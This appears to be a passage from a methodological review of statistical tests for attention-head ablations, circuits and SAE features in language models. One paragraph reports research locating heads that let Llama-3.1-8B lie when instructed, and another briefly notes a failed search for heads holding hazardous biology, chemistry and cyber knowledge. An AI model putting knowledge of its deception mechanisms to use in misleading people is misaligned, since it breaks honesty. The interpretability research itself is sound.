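|---|---|---|
| Maths (GSM8K) | 22.8 (Llama-3.2-1B) | 60.5 (Qwen-2.5-7B) |
| Code (MBPP) | 6.9 (Llama-3.2-1B) | 49.0 (Qwen-2.5-3B) |
| Swearing | 21.8 (Qwen-2.5-3B) | 80.0 (Llama-3.1-8B) |
| Rhyming | 17.4 (Qwen-2.5-3B) | 32.7 (Llama-3.2-1B) |

Average accuracy on four general benchmarks fell by only 0.1 to 3.7 points, but some losses on individual benchmarks were larger. Ablating the rhyming heads of Qwen-2.5-7B lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, by about 10 points. Ablating five random heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 6 points, compared with 40.6 for the selected heads.

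The maths heads found with one dataset also affected accuracy on another. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing the outputs of heads found with GSM8K lowered accuracy on a separate arithmetic test by 60.2 points, and zeroing those found with the arithmetic test lowered GSM8K accuracy by 37.2 points. Replacing the heads' outputs with their means instead of zero gave similar results.

Bair and colleagues compared the method with two simpler searches in Llama-3.1-8B. One ablates each head alone and takes the five with the largest effects. The other, a greedy search, starts with the head whose ablation does the most damage. It keeps that head ablated, finds the remaining head whose ablation does the most additional damage, and repeats this until it has five. The compressed sensing results are for balanced masks, which ablate every head about equally often.

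| Search | Runs | Maths | Code | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5,120 | 55.4 | 20.0 | 87.5 | 59.3 |
| One at a time | 1,024 | 47.9 | 17.0 | 59.9 | 43.4 |
| Compressed sensing | 100–200 | 48.4 | 16.0 | 85.4 | 34.5 |

Greedy search did best on every task, but compressed sensing came close on three of them with a small fraction of the runs. Masks that ablated each head independently did worse on maths, code and rhyming. With 100 such masks at a rate of 0.02, about 13% of heads would never be ablated, so the regression could not detect them.

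The comparison favours compressed sensing in two ways. The 48.4 for maths comes from one run of the search, whereas the average over three seeds was 40.6. The count of runs also leaves out those needed to choose the settings. Bair and colleagues recommend starting with 100, 200 and 300 masks at each of three ablation rates and keeping the combination whose heads do the most damage when ablated. Trying all nine combinations takes 1,800 runs, more than ablating every head once.

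Most of the five heads in a set probably matter little. For maths in Llama-3.1-8B, two heads alone accounted for a drop of 35 points. An earlier study found that one of them attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second, which is good independent evidence for both. The other three vary from search to search. With 100 masks, compressed sensing found on average only a third of the top five heads from the one-at-a-time search. Bair and colleagues say they chose five heads to allow for noise.

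The swearing results show that adding up individual effects can be unreliable. Ablating one head in layer 11 reduced swearing by 81.8 points, but ablating all five heads from the one-at-a-time search, including that one, reduced it by only 59.9. Either ablating some of the other four heads counteracts the effect of ablating the first, or the measurement is very noisy. Noise is plausible because the dataset has only 12 prompts. The search also used half of them, so the final swearing scores are not an independent test.

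Bair and colleagues excluded "universal" heads, such as the two whose ablation destroys maths performance in Llama-3.1-8B, because ablating them harms many tasks. This filter partly explains why the remaining heads are more specific. Their conclusion that larger models localise capabilities more strongly also needs qualification, because the smaller Llama models lost a larger share of their original GSM8K accuracy: 69% for the 1-billion-parameter model and 62% for the 3-billion one, against 52% for the 8-billion one. The smaller models' drops in percentage points were no larger because they started with lower accuracy.

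Neither this method nor the other searches found a comparable set for hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in Llama-3.1-8B. The knowledge may be spread over many heads, or several heads may be able to replace one another. It may also lie mainly in the neurons, which the study did not ablate.

### Searching for heads that work together

Another approach is to fit a gate for every head. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, multiply each head's output by a number G between 0 and 1 and adjust all these gates together by gradient descent, without changing the model's weights. They minimise

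−Σ log P(target text | gates) − λ Σ σ⁻¹(G),

where σ⁻¹ is an increasing function that they clip at extreme values. A positive λ pushes gates towards 1, and a negative λ pushes them towards 0. Nam and colleagues fit the gates once with each sign, starting both times from a fit with λ = 0. If a gate stays high even when the penalty favours closing it, they call the head facilitating. If it stays low even when the penalty favours opening it, the head is interfering. If the gate follows the penalty, the head is irrelevant.

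Because the gates change together, the fit accounts for interactions. When the penalty favours closing gates, the fit can close the gate on either head A or head B, but not both. If it closes B's gate, A is classified as facilitating and B as irrelevant. Another fit might do the reverse, so repeated fits can reveal both heads.

Nam and colleagues ran ten fits for each of four Llama models on three kinds of task. For questions about syntax, only about 1% of heads were facilitating in all ten fits, but about 70% were in at least one. For maths, 18% to 38% were facilitating in all ten. They conclude that the models contain several sets of heads that overlap little and can each do the task.

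About a quarter of the heads were facilitating in a typical syntax fit. If every fit had chosen the same heads, a quarter would have been facilitating in all ten. If each fit had chosen heads at random, about 95% would have been facilitating at least once and almost none every time. The actual figures are closer to random choice. Redundant heads would produce this pattern, but so would an optimiser that leaves gates open by chance when heads hardly matter. One could distinguish these explanations by testing on new text whether each set is sufficient and whether it stops being sufficient when a member is removed.

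A contrastive version of the method fits gates that preserve one skill and remove another. Nam and colleagues fitted such gates on five word tasks and tested them on a sixth, which is a stricter test than using new prompts for the same tasks. One aim was to stop the model from following instructions while leaving it able to learn from examples. When the sixth task was forming plurals, accuracy with instructions fell from 98% to 0%, while accuracy with examples fell only to 92%. Gates fitted to do the reverse were less selective. They reduced accuracy with examples to 0%, but also reduced accuracy with instructions to 21%.

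Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, instead look for the set of at most S components that most changes a chosen measure ℓ. In their study of gender bias, they replace heads' attention weights with those from a prompt that has "he" in place of "she", or the reverse, and measure how this changes the model's preference between a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation. They let each mask entry m_i vary between 0 (no replacement) and 1 (full replacement) and minimise

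1/(1 + ℓ) + λ₁ Σ m_i + λ₂ Σ m_i(1 − m_i).

The second term keeps the set small, and the third pushes entries towards 0 or 1. Since ℓ depends on the whole set, the search takes interactions into account without estimating them separately.

In GPT-2 small, allowing for interactions between heads made little difference. With a fifth of the heads, the method scored 0.115 on the WinoBias dataset, compared with 0.116 for greedy search and 0.111 for taking the heads with the largest single effects. The method took under 3 minutes, and greedy search took 68 minutes. The advantage over ranking heads by their single effects was much larger in Llama-3.2-1B, where the method scored 0.752 with a tenth of the heads and the ranking scored 0.279. Yan and colleagues selected and scored the sets on the same 160 examples, so these scores are probably all too high.

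The simplest way to allow for interactions is greedy search, which measures each new head with the earlier choices already ablated. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, used it to find heads that help Llama-3.1-8B lie when a prompt tells it to. At each step, they added the head whose removal reduced lying the most. They used questions that the model nearly always answered correctly when asked normally and incorrectly when told to lie. With 12 of its 1,024 heads ablated, the model gave wrong answers when told to lie about as rarely as it normally did. They also describe improvements in longer conversations and give an example with 20 heads ablated.

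Greedy search can find a backup head once it has ablated the head that the backup replaces. But it can't detect A or B, because ablating either one has no effect while the other is intact. The search also needs about 12,000 comparisons to choose 12 heads from 1,024.

Modelling interactions isn't always worth the extra runs. Bair and colleagues report that ProxySPEX, which estimates interactions explicitly from random masks, lowered Llama-3.1-8B's maths accuracy by 41.9 points after 500 runs. Their additive method lowered it by 41.1 points after 300 runs, although it searched all 1,024 heads and ProxySPEX searched only 96.

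### Testing a recovered set

None of these searches controls the FWER or the FDR. Bair and colleagues' method returns five heads whether or not five heads matter. A greedy search finds a best head at every step, even when no head has an effect. Among about 1,000 such heads, the best would appear to have an effect of about 3.2 standard errors.

The simplest remedy is sample splitting, which here means ablating the recovered set on prompts not used to search for the set or choose the settings. Suppose that on these prompts the ablation turns 12 right answers into wrong ones and 3 wrong answers into right ones. If the ablation did not affect accuracy, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction. Under that assumption, the two-sided p-value is 0.035. The researcher needs a further correction, such as Holm's rule, only if she tests sets for several capabilities.

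To find out which heads in the set matter, she can ablate the whole set and then restore one head at a time. Restoring either A or B brings back all the lost performance, so this test detects redundant heads that single ablations miss. Restoring a head that contributes nothing has no effect. With five heads, she needs to correct for only five tests.

She can also repeat the search with new masks and new prompts each time and apply the bound from stability selection. If each run selects five of 1,024 heads and she keeps only heads selected in at least 90% of runs, the expected number of false selections is at most 25/(0.8 × 1,024), or about 0.03, under the same assumptions as before. The prompts must change along with the masks, because otherwise a head that matters only for those prompts would be selected repeatedly.

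A head that is missing from the selected group in many runs may still matter. In *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021) used learned masks to find units that control whether a verb is singular or plural in an LSTM, an older type of language model. Over 25 runs, they found three units every time and three others in 32%, 44% and 56% of runs. The unit found in 44% of runs was one of two that an earlier study had found by ablating units one at a time.

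The random masks also allow a permutation test. To test one head, the researcher shuffles the labels that show which runs ablated it. For maths in Llama-3.1-8B, Bair and colleagues used 100 masks at a rate of 0.02, which ablates each head in about two runs. There are only 4,950 ways to choose two runs out of 100, so the p-value for a head ablated in two runs can't be lower than about 0.0002. Bonferroni's threshold for 1,024 heads is 0.00005, so such a head could not pass, however large its effect. A search of this size can suggest candidates, but confirming them requires more masks or a separate test of the few heads it selected.

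## Comparing a claimed group with random groups and random networks

Sample splitting can show that ablating a group of heads harms performance, but not that the group matters more than others. Later layers rely on the output of most heads, so many other groups might pass the same test. To claim that a group matters more, a researcher has to choose what to compare it with, and whether the result is significant can depend on that choice.

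Suppose that ablating any of the 12 heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small lowers the logit difference by 0.5, that ablating any other head lowers it by 0.05, and that these effects add up. A researcher claims that five particular first-layer heads carry out a task. Only about two in a million random sets of five heads from the whole network would lower the logit difference as much as her group does, because all five would have to be in the first layer. But any other five first-layer heads would lower it by the same amount.

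| Comparison | What a significant result shows |
|---|---|
| Random groups of equal size | The group has a larger effect than most groups of its size |
| Groups matched for layer and activity | The layer and activity of its members don't explain the effect |
| The same analysis on networks with random weights | The result depends on what the network learned in training |

### Random heads and heads from the same layers

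In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) compared a set of heads in GPT-2 small with random and layer-matched sets. The task was to complete a repeated sequence of four words. Huang zeroed each of the 144 heads in turn on 100 examples and picked the five whose ablation most lowered the log-probability of the correct word. Three were in the first layer, one in the second and one in the last.

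On 100 new examples, ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. The average was 0.029 for 1,000 random sets of five heads and 0.051 for 1,000 sets with the same number of heads from each layer. No set of either kind had an average as large as that of the chosen five, so both p-values were 1/1,001. There are only 10,164 possible layer-matched sets, and Huang had already measured every head's effect, so an exact comparison with all of them would have needed no further runs.

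Heads chosen for their large effects can easily beat random sets of heads. The rankings of the 144 heads on the two sets of examples had a correlation of 0.974, so the five strongest heads on one set were bound to be among the strongest on the other. They would also have beaten random sets if they were important for predicting text in general and had nothing to do with copying. The comparison is a harder test for a group that a researcher chose for another reason, such as its heads' attention patterns. Huang averaged the effects of ablating each head separately and did not ablate the five together, so the result doesn't show what they do as a group.

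To check whether the heads were specific to copying, Huang measured their effect on simple addition problems. It was about 0.27, two thirds of their effect on copying. The difference of 0.139 between the two effects was larger than for most random sets, but not significantly so (p = 0.078). In a planned repeat with 500 examples per task, the difference shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274). The five heads therefore stand out for their effect on copying, but not clearly for their specificity to it. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, five heads chosen the same way did pass the specificity test (p = 0.001).

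Addition is a weak control task here, because GPT-2 small got none of the problems right. A task the model can do would better show whether the heads also serve other skills. The zero score also illustrates why Huang used log-probabilities, since no ablation can lower an accuracy of 0% and all groups score the same.

Huang also found an error that no comparison between groups would reveal. GPT-2 joins the outputs of a layer's 12 heads and multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them. The code that Huang audited zeroed 64 numbers after this mixing, so it removed a slice of the layer's combined output instead of one head's contribution. The effects it measured correlated at only 0.057 with those of correct ablations, and the two methods had no heads in common among their top five. A researcher who made this mistake would make it for the random groups too, so her group could still show a larger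 effect than they did, but the comparison would not measure the effect of removing heads.

### Features matched for activity

Matching by layer isn't enough for SAE features, because some fire far more often or more strongly than others, and ablating a more active feature tends to do more damage. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* therefore compared features with controls from the same layer that had similar firing rates and activation strengths. The features came from four SAEs trained on two Pythia models.

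Researchers often interpret a feature by the text on which it fires. In this study, a feature counted as "enriched" for a token if that token came next more than four times as often when the feature fired as it did overall. The criterion correctly rejected all 16 artificial features, which included random directions and nearly dead features. To see whether enrichment implied a causal role, the study ablated the 150 most enriched features of each SAE on new text and computed

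S = (ΔL_token − ΔL_other) / standard error,

where ΔL_token is the increase in prediction loss where the feature's token comes next, and ΔL_other is the increase elsewhere. The ablation supported the interpretation if S exceeded 1.96 and ΔL_token was positive.

Of the 600 features, 405 had enough data and at least one matched control. The ablation supported 45% of these features, compared with 0.5% of the controls. If there were no real effects, S would exceed 1.96 for about 2.5% of the 405 features, or about ten, so multiple testing can't explain the roughly 180 that the ablation supported.

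The gap between 45% and 0.5% partly reflects how the study chose its controls. Each control was enriched for a different token but was tested on the original feature's token. It may rarely have fired where that token came next, in which case ablating it would have had little effect on the prediction there and mostly done damage elsewhere. That would make S negative, which may be why the controls passed less often than chance would suggest. The comparison rules out that ablating any equally active feature would pass the test, but other features that fire in the same places as the original might also have passed.

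The 55% that failed may still have a causal role. To measure the test's sensitivity, the study also ablated directions that should strongly influence the token's probability. In the smaller Pythia model, the test detected 90% of these directions, but it could still miss weaker effects. In the larger model, ablating these directions often had the wrong effect, so the test's sensitivity there is unknown. Activating features where they were normally silent, instead of ablating them, supported 65% of the interpretations, and at least one of the two interventions supported 70%.

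### Five tests of six circuits

A circuit may consist of edges as well as components. An edge from one head to another means that the second reads what the first has written to the residual stream. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six published circuits made of such edges. Two of them are in Tracr models, small transformers compiled from a program, so the true circuit is known. The other four came from trained models:

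- The induction circuit, in a two-layer model, continues a repeated sequence.
- The docstring circuit, in a four-layer model, predicts the next argument name in the description of a Python function.
- The IOI circuit, in GPT-2 small, is the one that Wang and colleagues found.
- The greater-than circuit, also in GPT-2 small, completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

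Shi and colleagues ran each circuit alone by replacing the values carried by all the other edges. They used zeros for the induction circuit and values from an altered prompt for the other three circuits. "Knocking out" a circuit means replacing the values on its own edges in the same way and leaving the other edges intact.

The equivalence test assumes that if a circuit does the task as well as the full model, each should score higher on about half the prompts. Its null hypothesis is that the circuit scores higher on between 40% and 60% of prompts. Shi and colleagues rejected this for all four circuits, which outscored the model on only 3% (induction), 7% (greater-than), 10% (docstring) and 24% (IOI) of prompts. The test ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit that scored slightly lower on every prompt would fail, while one that scored far too high on half the prompts and far too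 low on the other half would pass.

If a circuit contains everything relevant to the task, the network's scores with the circuit knocked out should be independent of the full model's scores. To test this, Shi and colleagues measured the dependence between the two sets of scores with a statistic that also detects non-linear relationships, and shuffled the scores among prompts to get a p-value. They rejected independence for the IOI and docstring circuits (p = 0.01 for both) and for the greater-than circuit (reported as p = 0.000). A p-value of zero is possible because they divide the number of matching shuffles by the total without adding 1 to each. Only the induction circuit passed (p = 0.669). A failure doesn't prove that the rest of the network can still do part of the task, because some prompts may be harder for any network.

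*Minimality* requires that a circuit contain no unnecessary edges. For each edge, Shi and colleagues measured the average absolute change in the circuit's score when they removed it. For comparison, they added a random path to the circuit and removed one of the new edges, repeating this 1,000 to 10,000 times. The null hypothesis is that, in over 90% of comparisons, removing the circuit's own edge changes the score more than removing an added edge does. They considered an edge unnecessary if they rejected this hypothesis.

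Shi and colleagues applied Bonferroni's correction over all the edges in a circuit. This makes the test easier for a circuit to pass, because a stricter threshold makes it harder to find an unnecessary edge. The IOI and greater-than circuits still failed. When they removed edges one after another, starting with the least important, the greater-than circuit could lose about 50% of its edges and the IOI circuit about 20% with little change in how closely they matched the model. This cumulative check is useful because one edge can compensate for the loss of another, as heads can.

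*Sufficiency.* The remaining tests compare the circuit with 100 random circuits, each built from complete paths from the model's input to its output. A circuit is faithful if

F = average of (model's score − circuit's score)²

is small. The null hypothesis is that the circuit is more faithful than fewer than 90% of random circuits. To reject it at the 0.05 level, the circuit has to beat at least 96 of the 100. The formula for permutation p-values leads to the same cut-off, since (1 + 4)/(100 + 1) is just under 0.05.

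Shi and colleagues also varied the size of the random circuits. The induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits with 30% of the model's edges, and the IOI and greater-than circuits beat even those with 90%. A random circuit that large can still do worse because it may lack a few crucial edges. If a circuit had 100 edges and a random one included each independently with a probability of 0.9, the random one would include all 100 only about three times in 100,000.

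Under *partial necessity*, knocking out the circuit should do more damage than knocking out a random circuit of the same size. All four circuits passed when Shi and colleagues drew the random circuits from edges outside the circuit being tested. The docstring circuit failed when they drew the random circuits from the whole model. A random circuit can then contain some of the docstring circuit's own edges, and removing a few of those may do as much damage as removing them all.

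For the IOI and greater-than tasks, knocking out the whole model did less damage than knocking out the circuit. This happened when the replacement values came from altered prompts, but not when they were zero. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from a knockout is not enough to judge a circuit.

| Test | Induction | IOI | Greater-than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |
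| Independence | Passed | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Minimality | Passed | Failed | Failed | Unclear |
| Sufficiency, against random circuits with | 30% of edges: passed | 90% of edges: passed | 90% of edges: passed | 30% of edges: passed |
| Partial necessity, against edges outside the circuit | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Partial necessity, against the whole model | Passed | Passed | Passed | Failed |

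The paper is inconsistent about some of these results. According to the caption of its summary table for the equivalence, independence and minimality tests, a tick means that the null hypothesis was rejected. But the induction circuit has a tick for independence with a p-value of 0.669, and an appendix counts retaining that null hypothesis as a pass, so the ticks must mean that the circuit passed. The docstring circuit passes the minimality test in the main text and the table, but the appendix lists only the induction and Tracr circuits as passing and describes more than half of the docstring edges as no different from random ones.

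A circuit passes the equivalence, independence and minimality tests when the data fail to reject the null hypothesis, which can also happen because there are too few data. If a circuit outscored the model on only 5 of 20 prompts, the equivalence test would give a p-value of 0.13, and the circuit would pass. If it outscored the model on 25 of 100 prompts, the p-value would be about 0.001, and it would fail. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss real differences. The induction circuit passed the independence test on a dataset of only 40 sequences, so its pass is weak evidence. To demonstrate equivalence, a researcher would have to reverse the hypotheses and reject the claim that the circuit outscores the model on less than 40% or more than 60% of prompts.

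The Tracr circuits passed, as they should. But Shi and colleagues could not apply the equivalence test to them, because the circuits match their models exactly and so neither ever outscores the other.

### Checking a claim while the experiment runs

Researchers who compare groups by ablation often look at the results before all the runs are complete. Asiaee's Certified Interventional Fidelity allows this, because its confidence sequences remain valid however often they are checked. It also requires researchers to state which prompts and interventions their claim covers.

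For circuits in the IOI task, the quantity of interest is recovery. The researcher runs GPT-2 small on a corrupted prompt, restores the circuit's heads to their values from the original prompt, and computes

recovery = (restored − corrupted) / (original − corrupted),

where each term is a logit difference. Values below 0 count as 0 and values above 1 count as 1. Asiaee tested five circuits with 3 to 13 heads, and their average recovery was between 0.959 and 0.972. With the intervals based on betting, the 13-head circuit needed 102 prompts to certify a recovery of at least 0.90 and 357 to certify 0.95. The 3-head circuit needed 110 and 840.

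Even a correct certificate of 0.95 recovery does not show that the three chosen heads are special, because random sets of three heads might recover nearly as much. The framework also covers paired differences, so the researcher can use it to compare her group with random ones. She could restore her group and a freshly drawn random group on each prompt, and stop testing prompts as soon as the interval for the average difference excludes zero. If she tests many groups and reports the best, she also needs to correct for multiple testing, and Asiaee suggests Bonferroni's rule or a method that controls the false discovery rate.

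The choice of intervention can matter more than the number of runs. In another experiment, Asiaee pruned a layer of a digit-recognition network from 512 units to 256. In both the original and pruned networks, he then swapped the values of some of the remaining units with those from another image. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, one pruned network made the same prediction as the original 99% of the time. When the chance was 50%, the two agreed only 69% of the time. A claim that the pruned network is faithful is therefore incomplete unless it states how the units were swapped.

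### Networks with random weights

All these comparisons take place within one trained network, so they can't show whether a method would find something equally impressive in a network that had learned nothing. The random BERT model in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* was such a network. Correcting for multiple comparisons removes its correlations with sentiment, but the paper's 2026 revision reports that a probe on the model's activations predicted the sentiment of 300 film reviews better than chance.

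A random network's activations still depend on which words the review contains, so a probe can learn that "wonderful" and "awful" go with different labels. No correction for multiple testing can account for the probe's success, because the activations carry information about sentiment. The success is due to the input and the probe, not to anything BERT learned.

The paper therefore proposes a test that works like a permutation test but uses random networks instead of shuffled data. The researcher applies the method to the trained network and computes a statistic, such as a probe's accuracy on held-out text. She then does the same for B networks with new random weights. The p-value is again (1 + b)/(B + 1), where b is the number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one.

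If a researcher's method searches for the best group of components, she has to repeat the search in every random network, because the best of 144 heads will look good in a random network too.

The paper applied this test to three probing tasks, using 100 random networks for each. In sentiment classification of 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of trained BERT clearly beat random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random networks. The advantage over random networks tended to grow in later layers. On parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than probes on random networks. Much of the information about a word's part of speech is in the word itself, and random layers preserve it.

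Predicting the coordinates of places from their names in Pythia-160M showed the clearest learned effect. Here, the random networks kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that first represent each token) and had random weights only in the layers above. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates, and a probe after the random layers explained about 38%. The trained model's last layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones. Most of the improvement over guessing is already present in the embeddings, and the trained layers add a small but unmistakable amount compared with random layers.

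BERT may have learned something about sentiment even though the test did not reject the null hypothesis. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0099, so no layer could have passed a Bonferroni correction for 12 layers. Passing requires a p-value of at most 0.0042, which is possible only with at least 239 random networks. According to the paper, no dead-salmon result can survive the comparison with fully random networks, but a random network would still pass at the 0.05 level up to one time in twenty.

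Other comparisons test other explanations. Shuffling the labels tests for any association at all. Comparing the trained network with an earlier checkpoint shows what later training added. The paper also suggests rotating the activations at random. This hardly affects a linear probe, whose weights can be rotated to match, but it is useful for testing claims about single neurons because it mixes each neuron with all the others.

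A random network can be too weak a comparison for ablations. It can't do the IOI task, so no ablation could make it noticeably worse, and almost any group in the trained model would appear unusually important. The comparison is more demanding when the statistic measures how well a circuit reproduces its own network's output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies in which methods for finding circuits produced acceptable explanations even of random networks.

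### Several explanations that fit equally well

The paper's main argument is that the data may fit several incompatible explanations equally well, which statisticians call non-identifiability. Neither random networks nor corrections for multiple testing can solve this problem. In the paper's example, a network has an input X, which is 0 or 1, and two components A and B that each copy X. The output is 1 if A or B is 1, so it always equals X.

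A researcher looks for the circuit by ablating every component outside a candidate, which means setting it to 0. A alone, B alone, and A and B together each reproduce the output perfectly. More data would not distinguish them, because X has only two possible values and all three circuits are right for both. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between A and B. In a larger network built this way, A and B could each beat every random group and so get the smallest possible p-value.

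Setting A or B directly does distinguish the three circuits. If she sets A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B omits A and wrongly predicts 0. The circuit containing only A fails in the same way when she sets B to 1. Only the circuit with both components predicts every result. But in a large network, she doesn't know in advance which interventions would separate the candidates. Until she finds them, she should report that either A or B is enough, instead of naming only the one her algorithm returned.

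The paper argues that most common questions in interpretability have this problem. Believing that a network runs one true algorithm doesn't avoid it, because the evidence would still have to single out that algorithm. The two-component example shows only that the problem can occur, not how common it is in trained language models.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studies five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was again to continue a repeated sequence. Bayat Makou and colleagues varied how common the words in the prompts were, using four frequency bands and a mixed control condition. For each model and condition, they searched for circuits on three separate samples of prompts, which gave 75 circuits. The search removes an edge if doing so hardly changes the model's output.

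By the usual standards, all 75 were good circuits. Each outperformed 100 random sets with the same number of edges. This test is easier to pass than the one Shi and colleagues used, because the random edges didn't have to form complete paths. Knocking out each circuit was more informative. The model then got none of the 225 test prompts right in 69 cases, and at most one right in the other six.

Yet the circuits differed considerably. In the largest model, pairs of circuits from the same frequency band had an average overlap of 0.385, measured as the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. Two random sets of that size would overlap by about 0.014, so the search clearly finds something real.

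Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less (0.366), and the difference was statistically distinguishable from zero in all five models. To test whether the models process rare and common words differently, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the edges found in only one band's circuits and added them to the edges common to all conditions. If these extra edges did something specific to rare words, they should mainly improve accuracy on rare words. But their average benefit on the other conditions was 81% to 97% of that on their own band, depending on the model, so they were hardly specific to their band. They were still clearly better than random edges, with a benefit of 12 to 76 percentage points, compared with only 1% to 3% from adding the same number of random edges.

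The method can detect real differences. Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt after one cue and answering from memory after another. In six models where ablations had already confirmed that the two rules used different components, the same analysis found circuits that differed in both structure and function. In the Pythia models, the analysis could have missed advantages smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points, or differences within a component or between token positions.

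The way a researcher evaluates a circuit can hide such differences. Keeping all the outgoing edges of every component in the circuit, instead of only the selected ones, can raise accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Very different selections of edges may then look equally good, because the researcher is mostly testing edges that the search removed.

Repeating the search shows which edges are stable. In the Pythia models, 57% to 82% of the edges common to all conditions appeared in all three runs, compared with 1% to 2% of the edges found in a single band. Combining the three runs by majority vote, much as in stability selection, raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points.

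## From a significant association to a cause of behaviour

Researchers often test whether a group of components is associated with a behaviour, then report that the group causes it. For example, they may find that 20 SAE features are more active when a model gives wrong answers, and describe them as the features that cause the wrong answers. Correcting for multiple tests doesn't justify the causal claim, because the correction limits false positives only for the association they tested.

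### Three claims that can come apart

A researcher may claim that a component's activation is associated with the behaviour, that it helps to predict the behaviour even given the other components' activations, or that changing the component changes the behaviour. Comparing activations between prompts tests the first claim, knockoffs test the second and ablations test the third. The table gives cases in which some of these claims are true and others are false.

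| Component | Goes with the behaviour | Adds to the prediction | Changing it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of an important feature that later layers ignore | Yes | No | No |
| A feature that reflects a cause the researcher didn't measure | Yes | Yes | No |
| A head with the same output on every prompt, on which later layers rely | No | No | Yes |

A head whose output never varies can't correlate with anything. Zero ablation may still do great damage, while mean ablation would change nothing.

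If a researcher selects 100 features by their association with a behaviour, at a false discovery rate (FDR) of 5%, the number that influence the behaviour could be anything from 0 to 100. For example, feature 17,491 was associated with GPT-2 small's failures on "the keys", but ablating it did not reduce those failures.

### What activations can't reveal about interventions

Guo and colleagues ask whether any score computed from activations and outcomes on ordinary prompts can determine the effect of an intervention. The effect they have in mind is

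α = average over prompts of (edit × gradient),

which they call the intervention's attribution. The edit is the vector that the intervention adds to the activations. Steering adds a fixed multiple of a feature's direction, and ablation subtracts whatever the feature contributed on that prompt. The gradient states how much the output changes for a small change in each activation, and the product is summed over all activations.

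They prove that such scores generally can't determine α. A walker who has measured the altitude along a straight road doesn't know how steeply the land rises on either side. Similarly, prompts show how the output varies only in the directions in which the activations themselves vary. Let F be the network's output as a function of its activations x, let x₁ be one observed activation vector, and let ζ be a direction at right angles to every difference between observed activations. Then

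F(x) and F(x) + ζ · (x − x₁)

agree on every observed prompt, so every correlation, rank test and probe coefficient is the same for both. But if the average edit has a component along ζ, the two functions give different values of α. Choosing other multiples of ζ can produce any value, positive or negative.

In their experiments, Guo and colleagues compared prompts within sets that shared the same task, answer and length. Each set had at most 11 prompts, so its activations varied in at most ten directions, whereas GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions at each token position. Typically, more than 99.9% of a steering edit's length lay outside the observed directions. This figure is so high partly because the sets were small, and more prompts would cover more directions. Despite the proof, anyone with access to the network can still find the effect by computing the gradient, which takes one backward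 pass per prompt.

### Three sources of error in a probe's prediction

A linear probe does imply a prediction for an intervention. If the output rises by 2 per unit of a feature's activation across prompts, the probe implies that adding one unit will raise it by 2. Guo and colleagues split the gap between this prediction, ρ, and the attribution exactly:

ρ − α = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit–gradient covariance.

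The Stein residual is the difference between the slope across prompts and the average of the gradients at individual prompts. Suppose a feature is 0 on half the prompts and 1 on the rest, and the output jumps from 0 to 1 when the feature passes 0.5 and is flat elsewhere. The slope across prompts is 1, but the gradient at every prompt is 0. Neither number gives the effect of an edit as large as adding one unit to the feature, which would raise the output by 0.5 on average because it would change the output only on the prompts where the feature was 0.

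*The omitted-variable term* arises when the probe's estimate for a feature includes the effect of something else that varies with it. If features A and B always have equal activations and the model uses only B, a probe on A predicts a change of 1 per unit, but steering along A has no effect.

The edit–gradient covariance matters for ablations because they change a feature's activation more on some prompts than on others. Suppose a feature fires with strength 10 on a tenth of the prompts, and the output responds to it, with a slope of 1, only on those prompts. Setting the feature to zero gives an average edit of −1, and the average slope is 0.1, so multiplying the averages predicts a change of −0.1, whereas the true average change is −1.

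### Gradients and probes on four models

Guo and colleagues tested these ideas on GPT-2 small, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, using 11 tasks such as naming a country's language, simple addition and IOI. They chose candidate features with FDFI, an importance method that allows for correlated features. It transforms the features into uncorrelated coordinates, estimates how much each coordinate helps to predict the output, and divides the credit for each coordinate among the features that make it up. Near-duplicates therefore share credit, whereas under the conditional null hypothesis of knockoffs both can look useless. The researchers then used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to select features for each task at an FDR of 5%.

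For these features, the attribution of a steering edit was typically only 3% to 5% of the probe's coefficient. Guo and colleagues instead chose the features with the largest coefficients in another test and steered by a very small step. There, the coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times the measured effect. The gradient predicted the effect almost perfectly, as calculus nearly guarantees for a small enough step. When the steps were five times a feature's maximum activation, the gradient's prediction was off by more than half for most of the FDFI-selected features.

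Ablations of single features were a more demanding test. The gradient predicted the direction of the change correctly in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe. The probe scored below chance largely because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe uses only activations at the last token of the prompt, so it predicts no change for a feature that is inactive there. Fitting probes to activations averaged over all tokens almost eliminated this problem, but the new probes still disagreed in sign with the attribution in 16% to 54% of cases and typically predicted changes several times too large.

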